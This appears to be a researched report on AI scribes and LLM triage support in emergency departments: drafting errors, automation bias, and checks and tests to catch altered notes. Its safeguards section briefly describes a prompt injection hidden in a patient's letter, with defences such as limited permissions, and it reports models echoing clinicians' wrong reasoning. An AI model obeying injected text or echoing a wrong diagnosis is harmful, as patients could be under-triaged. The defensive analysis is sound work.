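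The set-up greatly affected the number of errors. With one prompt, GPT-4's 25 notes contained one major unsupported sentence and ten major omissions. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts first and write the note from the list, the totals were 25 and 47. The second method sounds more careful, and some experimental triage systems do something similar when they condense a note before choosing a triage level.

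People make these mistakes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. Their two best set-ups left out fewer sentences, about 3.4 and 2.2 a note, but different reviewers did the counting in the two studies. Asgari and colleagues also work at Tortus AI, and their starting prompts came from the company's product.

Williams and colleagues classified 48 fabrications in GPT-4's emergency summaries. In 15 of them, GPT-4 filled in words that the researchers' software had blacked out to protect privacy, which wouldn't happen in live use. But the sample included only patients who went home, which probably helps explain why the average error scored just 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7. Only three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse, and two of those were omissions: one summary left out that staff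 had activated the stroke team, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The summaries most often omitted physical examination findings.

At Davis, 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes. Another left out weight loss and fatigue the patient had mentioned. The doctors were volunteers who usually rated the drafts a few hours after the visit, so they could count only the errors they noticed.

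Doctors may not always correct such errors. Of the 960 notes for which the scribe's vendor could supply editing data, doctors left 14.9% completely unchanged. Those notes may have been good ones, since two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and the drafts are unlikely to have varied that much in quality. Some doctors must have read them far more critically than others, or just rewritten them for style.

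All three studies used models or scribes from 2024 or earlier, but more recent reports are not much more encouraging. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case, according to RT's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes*. The Hospitalist reports that in a case of back pain, the clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. NEJM Clinician notes that some of the recordings included accents, background noise or masks. A triage desk may have all of these at once. But the scale measures the general quality of a note, so a low score may reflect poor organisation as well as wrong facts.

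*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department* (Morey, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work correction takes. It compared AI and human scribes across 710 visits at the Mayo Clinic. For adults, the notes were about as good with either, but with the AI scribe doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each patient's notes instead of 1.8 and wrote 60% of the text themselves instead of 31%. Only five doctors took part, and a doctor's note is much longer than a triage note. Still, 4.3 minutes is longer than the average triage assessment in the chest pain study described earlier.

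### When a model builds on a false detail

Evidence suggests that an LLM recommending a triage level from an altered note often won't notice the problem. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented detail (a laboratory test, a physical or X-ray sign, or a medical condition). They gave the cases to six LLMs and counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail.

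The rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Newer models may not be better. The software vendor Respan reports that GPT-5 had a rate of 65% on the same test in a 2026 follow-up, though a vendor's summary is weak evidence.

Patient A's altered note is harder for a model to detect than these. A model might flag a laboratory test that doesn't exist, but people do have jaw ache for several days, so the model has no basis for flagging it. It may then output level 4, with the explanation that symptoms lasting several days make an emergency less likely.

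### Why staff accept it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied it in aviation, medicine and the military and attributed it to how people divide their attention. This explanation fits triage well, because a nurse watching a crowded waiting room has to focus where trouble seems likely, and a tidy note from a system that is usually right seems unlikely to cause trouble.

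Anchoring adds to this effect. If "level 3" is already on the screen when the nurse starts to think about Patient A, the nurse has to decide whether to disagree with it. Moving her to level 2 may then take a stronger reason than assigning her level 2 initially would have.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often this sort of influence changes an expert's mind. Pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected an error, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make those estimates worse. The researchers had too little usable data for a formal test, so the effect of time pressure is uncertain.

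Interruptions probably make errors easier to miss. A nurse hears Patient A say "40 minutes", goes to help someone who has collapsed, and comes back ten minutes later to a finished draft. By then the draft may be the nurse's clearest account of the conversation. This is a guess based on how triage nurses work, because none of the trials described here included interruptions.

Misspellings and half-finished sentences suggest a rushed writer and make readers slow down, but fluent text lacks these warning signs. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that AI-drafted notes read smoothly even when they contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment. In *AI Scribe Risk Awareness*, a set of slides for emergency doctors, Fitzgerald (2026) cites a comparison in which AI notes were preferred by 47% to 39% despite containing 55% more hallucinations. Fitzgerald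 also cites research that found wrong words harder to spot than misspelled ones.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

The most direct test of automation bias with an LLM is a randomised trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors looked at ChatGPT's advice.

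Doctors with the sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and for the leading diagnosis alone it was 18.3 points. Only half the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, so their effect on those cases was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected.

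The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have alone. It also tested diagnosis by doctors, not triage by nurses. But the doctors had over 12 minutes per case, no patients waiting, and recent training in this specific problem. A triage nurse may have none of these advantages.

A later trial suggests that some of the damage is avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw a cue about how far to trust each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

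Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes wrong advice convincing. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them an LLM-based assistant's answers and the sources it cited. The doctors judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

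In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who were already wavering may have been more likely to see a source as supporting the assistant, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

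The result is still worrying for Patient B. An LLM given his altered note could suggest level 3, citing a respiratory rate of 18 and speech in full sentences. A conscientious nurse who checked those reasons against the note would find both there. The check would seem to confirm the wrong level because the LLM took its reasons from that same note.

Other kinds of explanation don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

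Some results are much milder. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the prediction was wrong in only 120 of those observations. All 12 cases should fall within that group, which would mean the pathologists adopted about one in ten of the errors they saw. They could also look at the tissue itself, much as a triage nurse can look at the patient.

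### Nurses who did better with software

Despite the results of these trials, there is evidence that AI can help triage nurses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments. After the departments introduced a tool that recommends triage levels, nurses identified 83.1% of patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%, according to iatroX. The share they missed fell by about a fifth. The median time from arrival to a first care area dropped from 12 minutes to eight.

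That is much more evidence than any of the trials above provides, and it comes from real patients. But it compares periods before and after the change, so the tool may not explain all of the improvement. The economic study of the same tool by Levin and colleagues, including Taylor, has the same limitation.

The tool is the risk score described at the start. It isn't an LLM, as JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* points out, and it never reads the note. Deleting "sweating" from Patient A's note therefore wouldn't change the score, but the tool also can't use that symptom when the note is correct. Patient B is more exposed, because the tool will probably give him a lower risk score if the false respiratory rate of 18 gets into the vital signs field.

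The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Taylor and colleagues measured the average effect of a tool that was usually right, while the Pakistani trial measured what happened when the advice was wrong. Chanda and colleagues saw both effects in the same doctors. A department could reasonably adopt a tool because it helps nurses find more critically ill patients, while expecting the nurses to miss some of its mistakes.

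LLMs may not bring that average benefit, however. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

### One altered note in 400

In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. Deliberate alterations in a working department would presumably be far rarer, so they would do less harm overall, but each one would be harder to catch.

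If one note in 400 is altered and a nurse sees 80 patients a shift, the nurse would see an altered note once every five shifts on average, but would see none in more than a third of five-shift runs. At that rate, the department would have 100 altered notes over 40,000 visits. If staff caught 60% of them, 40 would get through.

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often nurses catch altered triage notes. Of 100 altered notes, ten would get through if the real rate were 90%, and 70 if it were 30%. Not all of the patients affected would be harmed, because some would be well enough to wait and others would arrive on a quiet night.

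Asking nurses to be more suspicious also produces false alarms. If they question 2% of the 39,900 sound notes while catching those 60 altered ones, they will raise 798 false alarms, and only about one in 14 of the notes they recheck will have been altered. Each recheck takes time away from waiting patients. After a few weeks of mostly false alarms, most people would question fewer notes, and the share of altered notes they catch would fall below 60%.

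Nurses also get little feedback. A nurse who accepts Patient A's altered note at level 4 may finish the shift before anyone discovers the heart attack. If the nurse never hears about it, the system will seem to have been right again.

Ordinary drafting errors also make altered notes harder to recognize. If triage notes had serious errors as often as the Davis clinic drafts did, 40,000 visits would produce about 2,120 serious errors, or 21 for every altered note. A nurse who spots that "several days" should be "40 minutes" would have good reason to blame the scribe, correct the line and call the next patient. That would protect Patient A, but nobody would look for the other 40.

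## Checks before a patient's priority is set

Patient A's altered note looks ordinary, so telling nurses to read more carefully is unlikely to help her. A useful check compares the note with something outside it, such as the patient, the monitor, the recording, or a triage level the nurse chose before the note appeared. The checks below are in the order a patient would encounter them.

### The nurse's own level first

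The nurse listens to the patient, looks at them and enters a provisional level before the software shows its draft note and suggested level. The note is hidden as well as the suggested level because a nurse who has read "several days" in the draft may choose level 3 for Patient A even without seeing the suggestion.

This order is meant to reduce automation bias. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on the radiologists' experience. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this approach on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer first took no longer over the task, but they agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong.

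Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's advice can do worse when that advice is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap between the first two groups could be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI scored 87% by itself, so deferring to it usually helped in this trial.

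A department worried about altered text has good reason to accept that drawback, because the provisional level is the one judgement the text can't have influenced. Entering it should take a few seconds. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study in which more than 500 nurses at seven New York hospitals made their own predictions of admission at triage, across nearly 50,000 visits. Predicting admission is a different task from setting a provisional level, but the study's scale suggests that busy nurses can record an extra judgement.

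This check misses any patient the nurse misjudges from the start. It also works only if the nurse has met the patient. A colleague who takes over the waiting room has only the text, so the provisional level should stay visible in the record.

### Reading the facts back

Before the patient leaves the desk, the nurse reads the main points of the draft aloud: what is wrong, when it started, and any illness or medicine that changes the risk. Patient A would hear "jaw ache and nausea for several days" and could reply that it began 40 minutes ago. The omission of her sweating is harder to catch, because she may not notice that a symptom is missing. So the nurse should finish with an open question, such as "What have I left out?"

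The nurse has to read the draft from the screen. A nurse who repeats the history from memory will probably say "40 minutes" and miss the error in the draft.

Reading the note back might take 20 seconds per patient, or about 27 minutes in a shift with 80 patients, which is a lot for one nurse. A department could limit it to patients about to go to the waiting room, since a wrong note does less harm to someone already on the way to a bed.

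Patient B can't correct his own respiratory rate, but he'll answer the nurse in short phrases, which contradicts the draft's description of him speaking in full sentences. Reading back works badly for patients who are confused, very breathless or inclined to agree with whatever a nurse tells them. An interpreter who made the original mistake may repeat it.

### Links from each statement to its source

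Some software can link each statement in a note to its source, so that clicking "several days" plays the few seconds of recording behind it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. A link makes checking easier if it leads to evidence that the model didn't write.

For Patient B, the link has to lead to the monitor's reading, because a link to the altered note would only show the same false respiratory rate. A model can also link to the wrong passage, so an ordinary program should check that any words the note quotes appear in the transcript.

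Checking one link may take five or ten seconds, so nobody at a triage desk will check them all. The best links to check are those for statements that make a patient look less urgent: a long duration, a "no" before a symptom, or a phrase such as "speaking in full sentences".

If the note omits a symptom, the nurse has nothing to click, so the software could instead show the nurse any symptoms in the transcript that are missing from the note. This would reveal Patient A's sweating, provided she mentioned it aloud and the transcript is intact.

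### A minimum-priority rule that reads the monitor

A minimum-priority rule is a fixed rule, independent of the LLM, that sets the least urgent level a patient may receive. For example, a hospital could decide that any adult with two vital signs outside the ESI limits must be at level 1 or 2. If only one is outside the limits, the nurse would still have to reconsider the patient's level, as is already the case under the ESI handbook.

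This rule would make Patient B level 2 if the program uses his real readings, because his respiratory rate of 28 and oxygen saturation of 91% are both outside the limits. If the program takes its numbers from the altered note instead, it gets a respiratory rate of 18 and the same saturation. Only one reading is then abnormal, so the rule leaves him at level 3.

A triage system can extract vital signs automatically through the hospital's information system. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai that use such a system. Respiratory rate needs particular care because in many departments a nurse counts the breaths and types in the number. The nurse should type it straight into the vital signs field, and the scribe should not have permission to fill or change that field.

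Once it is running, the rule takes almost none of the nurse's time. Its main drawback is overtriage. An adult with influenza may well have a fast pulse and fast breathing, and the rule would then put them in level 2 alongside Patient B. A hospital should test any proposed limits on its past visits to count how many patients would change level.

*Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* notes that pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen saturation in people with darker skin. A patient whose true saturation is below the limit may therefore have a reading above it. The article also cites an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings. A fixed rule would help with unequal follow-up, because it treats equal readings equally, but it would not correct inaccurate readings.

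The rule can't help Patient A, whose vital signs are normal.

### A symptom rule for a possible heart attack

Patient A needs a rule that depends on her complaint. A department might require an electrocardiogram within ten minutes for anyone reporting chest, jaw or arm pain who is over 50 or has diabetes, whatever their triage level. The triage nurse or registration clerk would select the complaint from a list as the patient describes it.

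Whether the rule still works on an altered note depends on its wording. Her altered note still mentions diabetes and jaw ache, so this version would catch her even if a program read only the note. A stricter version that also required sweating, or symptoms lasting less than a day, would miss her.

The checks have to cover symptoms that designers tend to forget. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* warns that algorithms trained largely on typical male heart symptoms can miss the fatigue, nausea and jaw pain that women often report.

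The best evidence in favour comes from the Californian study of high-risk conditions by Sax and colleagues, where undertriage barely delayed electrocardiograms. But every department in the study had such a protocol, so the study can't show how long patients would have waited without one.

Each test might take a technician five minutes and a doctor a few seconds. If the rule added four tests to a shift of 80 patients, they would take 20 minutes of technician time. The serious risk is false reassurance. A first electrocardiogram can be normal during a heart attack, so a normal result should never lower Patient A's priority level.

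### Tying a model to fixed flowcharts

A more ambitious design makes an LLM follow written rules throughout the conversation. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built at the University of California, San Diego, and based on 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide. One part of the system chooses a flowchart from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another classifies each reply as yes, no or unclear, and a third rewords the next question in friendly language. The recommendation comes from the end of the flowchart, and a clinician can retrace every step that led to it.

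If the program accepts only yes or no answers and takes its advice from the chart, an instruction hidden in a patient's reply can at worst turn a no into a yes.

The system is weakest at choosing the flowchart. On 2,000 opening statements written by LLMs, it chose the right one 84.66% of the time, and the right one was among its top three matches 95.29% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review reports the first figure as about 84% and attributes it to more than 30,000 simulated interactions, but most of those tested a different step. Errors often involved symptoms that patients mention together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, which an emergency department needs to tell apart.

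In the other test, the system handled 99.10% of 37,200 generated replies acceptably, which includes staying on the same question and asking for clarification. When replies were vague, it was both confident and correct only 23.5% of the time, and mostly held back. This caution is sensible for someone at home, but every repeated question takes time at a triage desk.

Liu and colleagues designed the chatbot for people deciding whether to seek care, tested it only on synthetic text, and gave it no way to recover from a wrong flowchart. A patient who opens with "my jaw aches" might get a flowchart about teeth, and following it correctly wouldn't help her if the problem isn't dental. If a hospital adapted the chatbot, the nurse should confirm the flowchart before the questions begin.

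### A second model

A hospital could also have a second LLM suggest a level. If that model receives Patient A's altered note, it will probably agree with the first, and their agreement will be very little evidence that the level is right. The second model should be given the original transcript and the monitor's readings, but not the draft, the first model's suggestion or the nurse's level.

A model that sees the nurse's level may repeat the nurse's mistake, which is a reason to withhold it even though the nurse has seen the patient. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the right one, 14 of the 21 versions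 became significantly less likely to include it. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, but GPT-4o's was 29.8 and Gemini 3 Pro's was close to zero.

Good reasoning from a clinician helped all 21 versions, by an average of 20.4 points. Some of that gain was probably repetition, because the clinician's list contained the answer. A hospital might accept some repetition in exchange for better advice, but it shouldn't accept it in a check, because a model that repeats the nurse's opinion can't reveal the nurse's mistake. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had.

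Even well-separated models may make the same error, as the models tested by Srirag and colleagues often did. Mount Sinai's results suggest that a nurse and a model may also share errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that nurses predicted admission with 81.6% accuracy and the model with 85.4%, and that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best individual AI agents was less accurate than expected, at 67.7% against 77.4%.

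Running one model many times is a cheaper alternative, but it removes only errors that vary from run to run. If a model consistently treats several days of jaw ache as a dental problem, it will do so in every run. Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs. On average, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models echoed from the clinician fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, but models still echoed 23.0% of suggestions that could cause moderate harm.

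### An alert when nurse and model disagree

After the nurse and a model have each assigned a level, software can compare the two. Wong and Wong propose this use for MECR-RAG, the Hong Kong retrieval system that missed fewer severely ill patients than nurses did. The nurse would triage as usual while the system analysed a copy of the note in the background. Most patients would trigger no alert. If a patient's level did not look urgent enough, the system would alert a senior nurse, who could confirm the level or make it more urgent.

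Sending the alert to somebody else is useful because, in the study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

The potential benefit is large because, at that hospital, patients in the urgent group typically wait about 32 minutes and those in the non-urgent group about 240. The published test statistic implies that the nurses also missed all six of the severely ill patients whom MECR-RAG placed in the non-urgent group. An alert could therefore have caught seven of the nurses' 13 errors, but not the other six, because the nurse and the system would have agreed.

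By the same arithmetic, the system would have raised between eight and 26 alerts about patients in the non-urgent group, among the 226 patients with follow-up. For a hospital with 300 visits a day, that is roughly 11 to 35 alerts a day. Seven of the original alerts would have concerned patients with a severe course, so the share worth acting on could be anywhere from about one in four to seven in eight. Staff would probably tolerate the alerts for years at the higher share, but start ignoring them within weeks at the lower one.

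Evidence from live use is mixed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who received colour-coded warnings during real visits. Over time, fewer of their visits began with a red warning, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. But the clinicians who most often left red warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspect that some had disengaged.

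The absence of an AI prediction can also mislead clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied an AI that withheld some of its predictions from hospital clinicians. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed the condition in more of the patients who had it (false negatives). A triage nurse who gets no alert about Patient A may take that as confirmation that the patient can wait.

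MECR-RAG takes about a minute per patient and doesn't take up the nurse's time. But the tested version reads the nurse's note, so an altered note would mislead it too. Wong and Wong tested it only on past visits and recommend starting with a trial in which staff don't see the output.

### Raising a level but never lowering it

Under a raise-only rule, software can make a patient's level more urgent than the one the nurse set, but not less urgent. The nurse can still lower it on their own judgement. If the nurse has recorded level 2 for Patient A and the software suggests level 4, Patient A stays at level 2. The rule takes no time at the desk, but it works only if the nurse's level is right. If the nurse worked from the altered note and chose level 3, the rule leaves Patient A at level 3.

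If the software could raise priority levels automatically, how much it crowded the urgent queue would depend on the model. Nurses in the Hong Kong study put 47 of 226 patients in the most urgent group, MECR-RAG put 56 there, and the same LLM without retrieval put 86. Automatic raises would therefore add at least nine patients to the group with MECR-RAG. With the plain LLM, they would add at least 39, an increase of more than 80%, and Patient A might wait behind many of those added patients.

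A strict rule also reduces the efficiency that hospitals buy these tools for. After three American departments introduced the risk score that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of patients at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, the shares at levels 4 and 5 rose, and the departments handled 9.6% more visits. Some of that gain probably came from nurses accepting a less urgent level than they would otherwise have chosen.

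A reasonable compromise is for the software to propose a more urgent level and a person to confirm it, as in the Hong Kong design. Requiring confirmation also makes it harder for someone to delay Patient A by raising everyone else's priority. The minimum-priority rule can still act automatically, because its limits are fixed and the hospital can count in advance how many patients it will move.

### The two altered notes

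The table assumes that the nurse who took the history recognised the danger, and that the recording and the monitor's readings are intact.

| Check | Patient A's altered note | Patient B's altered note |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's level first | Caught: level 2 is already on record | Caught: level 2 is already on record |
| Reading back | Caught if she corrects "several days" | Probably caught, because he answers in short phrases |
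| Source links | "Several days" leads to "40 minutes"; the missing sweating has no link | "Full sentences" has no source; the rate of 18 conflicts with the monitor |
| Vital-sign rule reading the note | Missed | Missed: only one reading is abnormal |
| Vital-sign rule reading the monitor | Missed: her readings are normal | Caught: two readings are abnormal |
| Early electrocardiogram rule | Caught: jaw ache and diabetes trigger the test | No effect |
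| Second model reading the note | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Second model reading the sources | May be caught | May be caught |
| Disagreement alert | Caught if the nurse's level came first and the model's is lower | The same |
| Raise-only rule | Keeps her at level 2 | Keeps him at level 2 |

The disagreement alert in the table has to go off whether the model rates the patient as more urgent or less urgent than the nurse does. The Hong Kong design flags patients whom the nurse has rated too low, so it wouldn't go off when the nurse chose level 2 and the model chose level 4. That gap doesn't endanger Patient A if the nurse's level stands, but it's a useful sign that something is wrong with the note.

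Reading back still works for anyone in the waiting room, even if the nurse taking over has never met the patients. The electrocardiogram rule protects Patient A and the monitor rule protects Patient B, whoever is on duty.

### Technical safeguards

IT staff can also make tampering harder, or easier to notice. Three safeguards address the access points described earlier.

The software can separate instructions from patient text by sending the hospital's instructions to the model in one place and marking everything from the patient as material to analyse. This makes the model less likely to obey a sentence hidden in Patient B's letter, but it could still happen. A stronger method extracts only fixed items from the letter, such as a list of medicines, and discards the rest, including any hidden instructions. It also discards useful details that don't fit any of those items.

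Limited permissions reduce the damage if the model follows an injected instruction. The account that runs the LLM should only be able to write a draft, not file a triage level, change a vital sign, open another patient's record or edit its own instructions. A successful prompt injection could then produce a bad draft, but the nurse would still have a chance to reject it. Staff accounts need limits too, and any edit to the hospital's instructions to the model should require a second person's approval.

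A digital signature can show whether a note has been changed since it was signed. When the software finishes a note, it computes the signature, a code derived from the exact text and a secret key. Anyone who opens the note can have the computer check the signature against the text. If somebody has changed "40 minutes" to "several days", the check fails. When a nurse makes a legitimate correction, the software signs the new version and keeps the old one. The key must not be accessible to anyone who could alter the note, because they could use it to sign their own version.

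A signature shows only that the text hasn't changed since the software signed it. If the scribe recorded Patient A's words incorrectly, her note would still have a valid signature. These safeguards therefore can't replace the checks at the desk, and even a hospital with no hostile insiders would need someone to ask her when the pain began.

### A minimum set for a small department

A small department may have one triage nurse, no senior nurse free to answer alerts, and little IT support. It could start with these five measures:

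1. The nurse enters a provisional level before opening any generated text.
2. The nurse reads the complaint and its start time from the draft to each patient bound for the waiting room, then asks what is missing.
3. Vital signs reach the record from the monitor or the nurse's own typing, never through the scribe, and a minimum-priority rule reads them there.
4. A short list of complaints triggers an early electrocardiogram at any triage level.
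5. The LLM's account can write drafts but can't file or lower a level.

The first two checks might add 25 seconds per patient, on top of an average triage time of 2.4 minutes in the chest pain study described at the start. Over 80 patients, that is about 33 minutes if every patient gets the read-back, and less if some go straight to a bed. If the department can't spare that time, it should ask whether the scribe saves at least as much time on typing. If not, the nurse may be better off writing the triage note by hand.

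Source links are worth having if the vendor already provides them. A second model and disagreement alerts can wait until somebody is available to respond, because Patient A will keep waiting if nobody answers the alert about her.

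## Tests before a system is used or changed

Most of the faults described so far would show up if the system were tested on old records, so a hospital can find many of them before any patient depends on it. The tests below are listed in order of increasing risk to patients, starting with those that carry none. The results at which a hospital should stop are proposals, because neither the studies above nor the laws described later set a pass mark for triage text.

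| Stage | What staff do | Result that should stop release |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Run local visits whose outcomes they know | The software misses more critically ill patients than the nurses did on the same visits |
| Repeated runs | Run each case many times | A plainly urgent patient falls to level 3 or lower in any run, and nobody can explain and fix it |
| Counterfactual tests | Change one detail and compare | A clinically irrelevant detail lowers priority more often than chance would |
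| Incomplete records | Delete one item and compare | The software treats a missing item as normal |
| Security tests | Attack a copy of the system, with permission | Injected text can file a level, or one person can edit the instructions alone |
| Silent running | Run the software on live patients with its output hidden | Results are clearly worse than on past cases |
| Limited use | Let a few nurses use it on chosen shifts | Nurses miss more urgent patients than before |

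Before seeing any test scores, the hospital should write down which results would stop the system from being used or changed. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on the project will be tempted to find reasons to accept a bad score.

### Past cases with known outcomes

Staff test the software on recent visits to their own department, giving it only the information the nurse had at triage. They then compare the triage levels it assigns with the nurse's levels and with what happened to the patients.

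Researchers can easily leak the answer into a test by accident. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,000 Boston records to resemble patients at the Hajj pilgrimage in Saudi Arabia. GPT-5.2 undertriaged 31.6% of the cases when given only fields such as vital signs and chief complaint, and 6.4% when the researchers added an invented conversation between nurse and patient. It recognised 19 of the 200 level-1 patients without the conversations and 186 with them.

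But another model had written those conversations from a prompt that included the correct ESI level and described how patients at each level should behave, from a level-1 patient who might be unconscious to a level-5 patient who mainly wanted reassurance. The researchers compared 50 of the conversations with the records they were based on and found no new clinical facts. They credit the improvement to richer context, but it seems more likely that the conversations gave away the correct level. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing a system on notes that a doctor finished after seeing the scan.

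A system's accuracy should also be compared with that of a crude rule. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 50 invented cases, 25 of which needed an emergency department at once. They point out that always sending the patient to an emergency department would score 50% and miss no emergencies. If 90% of the cases had been emergencies, the same rule would have scored 90%. The hospital should therefore test the system on its own mix of patients and count missed emergencies and false alarms separately.

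Comparing the system with an older statistical model, such as a random forest, is also useful. One random forest received the same fields as GPT-5.2. After training on 800 of the Hajj cases, it gave the right level for 54.5% of the other 200. GPT-5.2, without that training, gave the right level for 41.8% of all 1,000.

### How many urgent cases are enough

If the software misses a share *p* of urgent patients, the chance that it gets *n* randomly chosen urgent patients all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a test would find no misses 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes *p* about 3/*n*. With no misses in 300 urgent cases, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, and with none in 3,000, it is probably below 0.1%.

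A department with 40,000 visits a year, 15% of them urgent, sees 300 urgent patients in about 18 days and 3,000 in six months. One miss among the 300 raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule depends on the number of different patients tested, not the number of runs. In the urology study, four of the six chatbots recognised every emergency in every run, giving 75 correct answers each. Those answers came from only 25 cases, each run three times, and 25 cases without a miss only put an upper limit of about 12% on the miss rate. The rule also assumes a random sample of the patients who will turn up, but these cases were written for the test.

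Few systems will catch every urgent patient in a test. The Hong Kong system that did better than nurses still missed 4.6% of severely ill patients, and a system with that miss rate has less than one chance in a million of getting 300 in a row right. For triage levels as a whole, comparing the system with the hospital's own nurses is more realistic. Requiring zero misses is fair for parts that should never fail, such as the minimum-priority rule that protects Patient B.

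### Running the same case again

Cai and colleagues submitted every case three times, in separate conversations. The share of cases that got the same advice all three times ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health chatbot. In one of its three runs, Kimi 3.0 failed to send one emergency patient to an emergency department. If each case had been run only once, there would have been a two-in-three chance that Kimi's record on emergencies looked perfect.

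Claude gave the wrong advice in 5 of its 75 answers about emergencies (6.7%), and those five answers came from 3 of the 25 cases (12%). Both figures are worth reporting, because the first estimates how often patients like these would get bad advice and the second shows how many kinds of patient are at risk.

Three runs per case are too few to catch occasional errors reliably. If the software under-rates a particular patient one time in ten, three runs have a 27% chance of revealing it, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Computer time costs much less than staff time, so a hospital could reasonably run every case ten times and the urgent ones 30 times.

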